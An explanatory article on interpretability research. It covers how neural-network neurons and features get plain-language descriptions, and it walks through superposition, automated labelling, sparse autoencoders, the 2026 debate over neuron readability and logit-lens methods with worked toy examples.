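# Translating a neural network's internal numbers into descriptions people can understand

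## What it means to describe a network's numbers in words

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. People design the layout of the calculation and the training procedure. Training then sets the numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the guesses, and nobody writes down what each number is for. Much interpretability research tries to supply this information afterwards, in short, ordinary-language texts about parts of the network, such as "responds to the names of rivers". Many papers call such a text an explanation, but "description" is safer because the text may not explain anything.

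### Weights, activations and one small neuron

A weight, or parameter, is a number that is set during training and then stays the same for every input. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes from a particular input, so it changes with the input.

Most of the research concerns language models built as transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to them. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, leaves out a rescaling step and describes the residual stream as the token's starting vector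 plus everything the layers so far have added.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately, and its hidden units are called neurons.

One neuron with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the residual stream at some token holds just three numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5, 1). The neuron has three incoming weights, w = (2, −1, 0.5), and one further weight, the bias, which is −1. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the products gives the dot product of w and h. With the bias, the total is

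(2 × 1.5) + (−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1) − 1 = 2.

A simple rule, the ReLU, then replaces any negative total with zero. This total is positive, so the neuron's activation is 2. The neuron also has three outgoing weights, v = (0, 0.5, −1). Multiplied by the activation, they give the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream:

2 × (0, 0.5, −1) = (0, 1, −2), and (1.5, 0.5, 1) + (0, 1, −2) = (1.5, 1.5, −1).

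At another token, where the residual stream held (0, 1, 1), the total would be −1.5 and the activation 0, so the neuron would add nothing. The second step also holds for real neurons. Each adds its activation times one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

Real neurons have thousands of inputs instead of three. Many current models also use gated neurons, which compute two dot products, pass one through a smooth curve, and multiply the results. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, and the neuron then adds its fixed vector in reverse. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 442,368 neurons in 36 layers of 12,288 each, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues neurons. Anyone who prints the activations gets what *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*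 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls "lists of raw numbers".

### Directions that stand for concepts

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers think stands for one concept. A list of three numbers can be treated as an arrow in three-dimensional space, and a longer list as an arrow in a space with more dimensions. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) in the toy network stood for "this text is in French". Its dot product with the residual stream (1.5, 0.5, 1) is 1.7, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction should make the output more French. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to affect what the model does about it. They also allow for features shaped like curves or surfaces, because straight directions do not fit every case.

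The directions worth examining depend on the part of the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could scramble the axes of a space like the residual stream and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, without changing what the model computes. So there is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to mean something by itself. In a layer of neurons, however, the ReLU acts on each neuron's total separately. This sets individual neurons apart from other directions and makes training somewhat more likely to line concepts up with them, but doesn't guarantee it.

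Units often do not correspond to single concepts. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives as the most famous case a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The toy neuron shows how easily this can happen. The residual stream (0, −3, 0) points more than a right angle away from (1.5, 0.5, 1), but it gives 0 + 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, the same activation as before. Someone who saw only the 2 could not tell which input had produced it. A dot product reduces many numbers to one, so every neuron has different inputs that produce the same activation. This becomes a problem for descriptions when the inputs that actually occur in text or images fall into unrelated groups.

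According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere with one another, and a feature at strength 1 makes each neighbour look present at about 0.31. Rare features seldom occur together, and a function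 like the ReLU can filter out small false readings, so the benefit of representing more features can outweigh the interference.

It is less clear whether large language models use superposition. Barez and colleagues say that superposition in these models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image-model cases that made it famous. If concepts do overlap across neurons, a single neuron will often have no short, accurate description, and researchers must first separate the overlapping directions. They do this with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features.

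### Translation into concepts a person already has

Translating a network here means mapping its internal numbers to concepts that a person already has. The idea predates today's language models. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defined an interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept "into a domain that the human can make sense of". Images and text are such domains because people can look at them or read them, while abstract vector spaces are not. The tutorial dealt with what a network predicts, such as the class "boat", and deliberately left out its inner workings, but the definition extends to them easily enough.

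This definition is permissive, though, because it requires the mapping to end in something people can understand but doesn't require it to be correct. "Responds to the names of rivers" therefore counts as an interpretation of a unit that responds to something else. The definition also assumes that people have words for whatever the network uses. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, and they accept that some concepts may have no natural human description. The nearest familiar word for such a concept would be an approximation at best.

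### Three claims that a description can make

Describing a neuron as "the John neuron" might mean that it becomes active when the text mentions John, that it makes the model more likely to output "John", or that the network relies on it at some step of a longer calculation, such as retrieving the name after identifying whom a question is about. In the toy neuron, the incoming weights (2, −1, 0.5) determine what it responds to, and the outgoing weights (0, 0.5, −1) determine what it adds. These weights are separate, so a neuron that responds to mentions of John need not make the model more likely to output "John".

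Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its triggers, since password cracking and the New Testament have little in common, but it contributes the same word in both cases.

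Observation is enough to test a claim about triggers. The researcher runs a large and varied body of text through the network and checks whether high activations occur where the description predicts, and whether they also occur elsewhere. To test a claim about effects, the researcher has to run an experiment, switching the unit off (ablation) or adding its vector to the activations (steering) and watching how the output changes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used steering tests to show that descriptions drawn from activating inputs fail to capture what features do to the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. Sometimes a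 unit's effect also helps explain what triggers it. Cammarata mentions a "Titanic" neuron whose activations looked unrelated to the ship, because the labelling tool used only the preceding words, until it turned out that the next word was often "boat".

Experiments on effects can also mislead, because a forced activation may be nothing like a natural one. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its neurons was pushed up and then down. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." The pushes ranged from half to one and a quarter times the typical length of the residual stream. The reply is evidence of what a very large push does on one prompt, but only weak evidence that the neuron has anything to do with smallpox when the model reads ordinary text.

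A unit's role in a computation is harder to establish than its triggers or its effect on the output. Suppose a neuron in the layer after the toy neuron has incoming weights (0, 0, 1) and no bias. Without the toy neuron, the third number in the residual stream would be 1 and the later neuron would have an activation of 1. With it, the third number is −1 and the later neuron stays at zero. The toy neuron's role at this token is therefore to silence the later neuron, which may not be apparent from a list of the toy neuron's triggers or from the model's final output. Finding this role requires tracing which earlier units drive the toy neuron and which later ones use what it adds. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, mainly study a unit's role in the computation and treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary. They do so because people can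 disagree about what counts as one concept, and responses that look unrelated may share a regularity visible only in the computation.

For claims of this kind, Barez and colleagues recommend asking whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, and specific to it. Their necessity score is the share of performance lost when the component is ablated. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the score is 0.75. A component the network uses can still score low, because another part may do the same work.

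### A description can be clear and still be false

Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand and use a description. Faithfulness is how accurately the description reflects what the network represents or computes. A complete printout of the weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can understand it well enough to use it. A description that is easy to understand but unfaithful is worse, because the problem is much harder to notice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction, between faithfulness and "plausibility", or how convincing an interpretation is to people. In its example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of the program's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision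 process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the result can vary with the task and the model.

Comprehensibility and faithfulness call for different tests. To test comprehensibility, Barez and colleagues suggest giving people a description and measuring how much better they predict the model's behaviour on new inputs than people without one. This partly measures faithfulness too, since a false description should not help much. Checking whether different readers interpret the same description in the same way measures comprehensibility more directly. To test faithfulness, Barez and colleagues want researchers to intervene on the network. They complain that researchers tend to show how informative their outputs are to humans and pay less attention to interventions, and that this imbalance rewards persuasive descriptions over faithful ones.

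Even a careful description of a neuron can fit one set of sentences and still be false of the network as a whole. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked up the sentences that activated it most strongly. Among 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora, these included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. "Responds to questions about what songs mean" would be a clear description that fits. But when they tested the same neuron on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with dates and reported events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a sample from novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

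Neuron 221 was not an isolated case. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were strongly activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets, but they also found one in 82% of the sets for directions that the researchers had picked at random. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in the model's final-layer vector. Such a number is closer to a coordinate of the residual stream than to an MLP neuron, and there was little reason to expect it to have a clear meaning. The result is therefore weaker evidence against MLP neurons than it may seem, but the danger of trusting a single collection of text applies to any unit.

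A description of a single activation can get a detail wrong. For example, the system of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues names a particular king when the passage refers only to the dynasty. Sometimes more than one description fits. Barez and colleagues note that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" reflects a human choice that may be subjective. "Dog with a long, narrow head" might fit the same evidence. More pictures of borzois would not distinguish the two descriptions because borzois fit both, but a picture of a saluki, another breed with a long, narrow head, could do so.

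## Descriptions drawn from the inputs that activate a unit

The oldest way to describe a unit is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, pick out those that activate the unit most strongly, and name what they have in common. The resulting description is a claim about what activates the unit. At first, researchers examined the inputs and named the patterns themselves, which is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Much of the later work went into automating both steps and scoring the descriptions.

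### From marked pixels to written labels

In 2017, Bau and colleagues automated the naming of neurons in image networks with Network Dissection. The method relies on Broden, a collection of images annotated to show which pixels belong to which concept (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*). It compares the area of an image where a neuron is active with the area marked for each concept, and scores the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If a neuron is active over 100 pixels, a boat covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50 / (100 + 150 − 50) = 0.25. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

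If a neuron responds to something missing from Broden, its label can at best be the nearest concept on the list. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues trained a captioning model, MILAN, on human annotations to write a free-form phrase for each neuron instead of choosing from a list. In *LINE* (2026), Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues object that such phrases are often too specific and miss the broader concept.

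Bills, Cammarata and colleagues brought the approach to language models in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). Most later pipelines follow theirs, which Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues outline in *Circuit Insights* (2025). Their pipeline collects the passages that activate an MLP neuron most strongly and gives them, with the activation at every token, to a larger language model, which writes a description. To test the description, Bills and colleagues gave it to another model with a passage, but without the activations, and had that model predict how active the neuron is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

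Four tokens are enough to show how this simulation score works. Take the text "The Danube flooded Vienna", treat each word as one token, and suppose that two candidate labels lead to these predictions:

| | The | Danube | flooded | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted from "names of rivers" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "proper names" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

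The true activations average 3, so they differ from their average by −3, 5, −1 and −1. The "names of rivers" predictions average 2 and differ from it by −2, 6, −2 and −2. Multiplying the differences token by token and adding up gives 6 + 30 + 2 + 2 = 40. To put this on a scale from −1 to 1, one divides by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

40 / √(36 × 48) ≈ 0.96.

The same calculation for "proper names" gives 32 / √(36 × 64) ≈ 0.67. This is fairly high, even though the label is badly wrong about "Vienna". The mistake would not have shown up in a passage with no other proper names. The score also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the predictions, so predictions of 0, 4, 0 and 0 would get 0.96 too, although they put the neuron's response to "Danube" at half its true strength.

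Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute. The detection test, used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, needs only one prediction per passage. A judge model receives the description and a set of passages, and predicts whether each passage activates the unit. If five of ten passages activate the unit, and the judge model picks four of those five and one of the others, its accuracy is 80%. The test doesn't measure whether the description identifies the right token or the right strength. Its difficulty also depends heavily on the passages that don't activate the unit. "Something about geography" may score as well as "names of rivers" if those passages are random text, but passages about lakes and canals would distinguish the two descriptions.

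### Where labels from top examples go wrong

A label written from the twenty passages that activate a neuron most strongly may leave out other things the neuron responds to more weakly. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. Here the weaker responses are at least related to the label, but someone who looks only at the strongest examples can't know that.

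A gated neuron passes a gate value through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by an input value, so even the sign of its activation is ambiguous. With the curve that many current models use, a gate value of 2 and an input value of 3 give an activation of about 5.3. A gate value of −1 and an input value of −3 also give a positive activation, about 0.8, because the curve is slightly below zero for negative gate values. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) therefore separates the four combinations of gate and input signs, which in some cases have quite different functions. A list of top positive activations may mix two of these combinations and leave out the other two.

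The token where a unit is active need not be the one that triggered it, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that a language model shown only highlighted activations will often give a description like "variety of words on variety of topics". Their method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier tokens contributed strongly through attention and hides the rest of the passage before asking for a description. This helped, for example, with a unit that activates on references to entities the text has already mentioned, a pattern that is hard to see from the active tokens alone.

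A unit's description can also depend on the text collection used to write it. Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT neuron seemed to respond to questions about song meanings in Quora text and to dated events in Wikipedia text. Scoring may miss this dependence if a researcher writes the song label from half of the Quora sentences and tests it on the other half, because both halves share the same bias. Catching it requires test passages from a different collection.

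In 2023, however, the main complaint was that most neurons seemed to have no good label. Cammarata cites two results from that year. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bills and colleagues found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on their most generous measure.

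If a neuron does several things, a natural response is to give it several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that separate a neuron's activating texts by meaning and revise the descriptions against its actual activations. On three open models, predictions based on these descriptions correlated better with the true activations than predictions based on descriptions written in a single pass. Longer descriptions should bring some improvement anyway, since each added clause gives the predicting model another chance to be right. Most of the field instead looked for better units than neurons.

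### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations in terms of a large dictionary of directions. Call the activation vector x. The encoder computes a strength f for each of m features, where m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x, and a ReLU keeps the strengths from going below zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by its direction d and adds everything up:

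x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where b is a fixed vector. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the second term by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

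Suppose that x = (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reconstruct x perfectly with strengths 3 and 4, and the third does so alone with strength 5. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for "this text is in French", the SAE has replaced two uninformative numbers with one that people can interpret. However, lowering the strength from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 in reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the SAE slightly underestimates the feature's strength. Some later SAEs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

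SAE features get labels in much the same way as neurons do. Because a feature is inactive on most inputs, it is practical to sample its whole range of activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this for transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that approximate an entire MLP layer instead of reconstructing one activation. They sort a feature's activations into 20 bands by strength and draw 100 examples, giving each activation in a band of n members a weight of 1/n^0.9. A band with 100,000 members is then only about twice as likely to supply an example as a band with 100. The language model that writes the label therefore receives rare strong examples as well as weaker ones.

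Features are generally easier to label than neurons, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues point to earlier findings that some features respond to patterns so specific that the labelling model either names the wrong trigger or writes something too vague to use, and that others are still polysemantic. The labels also don't cover the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. More fundamentally, they describe a second network trained to imitate the first, and the dictionary may reflect the SAE's training more than anything the original network uses. High scores don't rule this out, since features from networks with random weights can also get labels that score well.

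### Cammarata's case for returning to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped start the OpenAI labelling project, argued that researchers had turned away from neurons because of a misreading. The argument starts with InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, the new reading is that the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape found in both. In another well-known example, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had taken this for superposition, with later neurons reading the car back out of the combination, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

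The late layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. Retraining the model with ordinary design improvements, but the same size and data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. The superposition account predicts instead that each neuron in a smaller network will respond to more unrelated things.

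For language models, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then develops offshoots, which are patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata treats the positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation as separate poles, so a gated neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two poles with one job each. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

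The result depends heavily on what counts as "related". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and cares more about why things share a neuron than about the exact number. But people are good at finding connections. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a high rate of apparent unity is weak evidence without the rate for random directions under the same procedure. Watching a neuron develop during training gives better evidence, because the order in which its triggers appear does not depend on the observer's skill at finding connections. The 2023 figure of 1.7% and the 2026 figure of 90% cannot be compared directly to measure progress, because the models and criteria both differ.

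Refuting superposition would also not by itself show that neurons are readable, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists ways this can happen. In the simplest, a network has as many neurons as concepts, but the concepts' directions lie at an angle to the neurons, so each neuron responds to several concepts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but doubts that it occurs in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that having superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. On this view, researchers could read MLP neurons directly but would still need another method for the residual stream.

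Other researchers were less impressed, according to the same news report. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic expectations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of the field. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's percentages, since someone could correctly label almost every neuron and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

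### Goodfire's measurements

Potts's complaint was weaker after November 10, when Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They described three ways neurons could have turned out to be hopeless units to interpret: a neuron might have no identifiable role of its own, its strong activations might have nothing in common, or no description might be precise enough to predict those activations.

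Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few small MLPs, called experts, and a shared expert also processes every token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model, its loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2, which is a common value, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the right token about 6% less probability. This result bears on the old worry that labels based on top examples ignore weak activations. If those activations hardly matter to the model, such labels lose little by ignoring them.

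The figure covers less of the model than it seems to. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the test kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same 2.9% rise to 12%. The network is still sparse by either measure, so the correction weakens the result without overturning it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had also found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

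inneratom-ai's measurements on 23 open models raise a more serious difficulty. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the 2.9% limit, but they need more of them in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The increase is smaller in other families, from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3. Labels for 286,000 neurons do not amount to an explanation of one token that a person could read, even if every label is correct.

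The router may also account for some of the apparent neatness, because it sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router had sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed, so the result may not hold there.

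To find out how many things a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced its connections to earlier and later units in many different contexts. They grouped contexts with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". Golimblevskaia and colleagues cluster the activations of transcoder features in a similar way. A neuron with one mode plays one role in the computation, but the texts that activate it may still look unrelated to a reader. Tigges and colleagues also accept that "Some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". Shone and Dunlap, who looked at what neurons add to the output, came to a similarly favourable view of neurons.

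Language-model agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a description that is much too broad could still pass. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how well the descriptions would work for searching ordinary text, where most neurons are seldom strongly active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 10 out of 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both those 10 and the other 990. It will correctly flag nine or ten passages and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly five out of six flagged passages will be false alarms.

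In the harder simulation test, the researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a judge model had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage where activations were high. If ablation did 100 units of damage and at most 80 were recoverable, the simulation would have recovered about 58. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives most weight to the activations that the model depends on, which makes it the best evidence in the study that the descriptions are faithful. However, the test simulates one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show whether small errors across thousands of simulated neurons would add up or cancel out.

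For the last test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, and some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that can do this has captured something that activates the neuron, though it may have missed other things that do.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts all these results rest on. The point of interpretability, on this view, is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and descriptions that work on ordinary documents could fail there. The post proposes testing them on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, on system prompts, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a simple standard, which is whether the description tells a researcher more about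 the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. This is the problem of Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT neuron again, and a larger collection of ordinary text would not solve it. Nobody has yet published an independent check of the 90% estimate, although inneratom-ai has announced one.

### Making new inputs to test a label

Research on image models has also moved from collecting examples to forming a hypothesis and testing it on new inputs. Image generators make the testing easy, because a researcher can generate pictures from a proposed label and see whether the neuron responds.

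Ji and colleagues' system, SIEVE, first discards neurons that don't seem to respond to anything in particular, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is high relative to their median. For each remaining neuron, it takes the 20 images that activate it most, crops them to the active region, and groups the crops by appearance. It then picks the best-matching concepts for each group from a vocabulary. Finally, an image generator produces pictures of each concept, and SIEVE measures how often they activate the neuron. For one neuron, the top images had matched both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Generated pictures of the first activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the second, so the second label was probably a coincidence of the original images.

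SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86% across neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The best earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, reached 58%, and MILAN and Network Dissection reached about 46% and 45%. Part of this lead comes from the design of the comparison, which measures how well labels activate a neuron, because SIEVE discards labels that fail to do so. The final layer offers a more independent test because each neuron there stands for a known class, such as a breed of dog, so its correct label is known. SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect performed almost equally well on that test.

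LINE, the system of Zaigrajew and colleagues, repeatedly revises its hypotheses about what activates a neuron. It starts with a scoreboard of ten object names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept that covers the top three. For one neuron, the first guess was "pool table", but "weightlifting" activated it more, and the final step suggested "physical exercise". About a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from the vocabularies that earlier methods used.

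On a benchmark that also uses generated pictures, pictures of LINE's labels activated the neurons more than control images did about 95% of the time. Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked the labels on existing images, by correlating a neuron's activation with how well each image matched the neuron's label. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average correlation was only about 0.08, though this was higher than for the three rival methods. The correlation may be low partly because most images have nothing to do with any given label, which leaves mostly noise to correlate. It would also be low if a label named something that reliably activates a neuron but left out many of the other things that activate it.

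## Descriptions drawn from a unit's effect on the output

Labels drawn from activating inputs don't describe what a unit does once it is active. To describe that effect, researchers can take the vector that the unit adds to the residual stream and list the words it makes the model more likely to output. A label such as "promotes the names of rivers" takes little compute to produce this way, because the vector is fixed and the model already contains a matrix for turning vectors into scores for words.

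### The logit lens

A language model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row and the residual stream is that token's score, or logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied the same step to earlier layers. For the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ, this "logit lens" gives

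LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. *J-Space*, an introductory article on Hugging Face, explains the result as the scores the model would give if all the later layers added nothing.

The toy neuron from earlier added (0, 1, −2) to the residual stream, which changed it from (1.5, 0.5, 1) to (1.5, 1.5, −1). Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and leave out the rescaling:

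| Token | Row of W_U | Score before | Neuron adds | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 2, −1) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| money | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| the | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

For "river", the neuron's contribution is (0 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (−1 × −2) = 4. After the softmax, the probability of "river" rises from about 1% to 79%, and that of "money" falls from 72% to 11%. The middle column depends only on the neuron's vector, so a researcher can label the neuron "promotes 'river'" without running any text through the network.

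### Correcting for the layers in between

In early layers, the logit lens tends to give lists of words that make no sense. It assumes that a direction means the same thing early on as it does after the last layer, but later layers can replace what an early layer wrote. Suppose an early layer of the toy network writes u = (1, 0, 0). The scores for "river", "money" and "the" are 0, 2 and 1, so the logit lens gives "money". But suppose the later layers respond to u by adding (−1, 1, −1). The total change to the final vector is then (0, 1, −1), which gives scores of 3, −1 and 0, so the actual effect of u is to promote "river".

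Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens (2023) adds a step for each layer that multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector before the unembedding. Training adjusts this step to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens is useful for seeing how early a prediction takes shape, but *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, points out that matching the prediction is a different goal from showing what an intermediate layer represents. For example, when a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, training rewards the tuned lens for turning a representation of spiders into "eight", although "spider" would be the more informative description.

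The newer Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what the later layers do to a vector on average. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it with a matrix of derivatives. Each entry is the change in one number of the final residual stream per small change in one number at layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

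The average covers 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text, every token position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The lens then replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later in the text. If the later layers of the toy network typically respond to u as described above, J_ℓ turns u into (0, 1, −1) and "river" scores highest.

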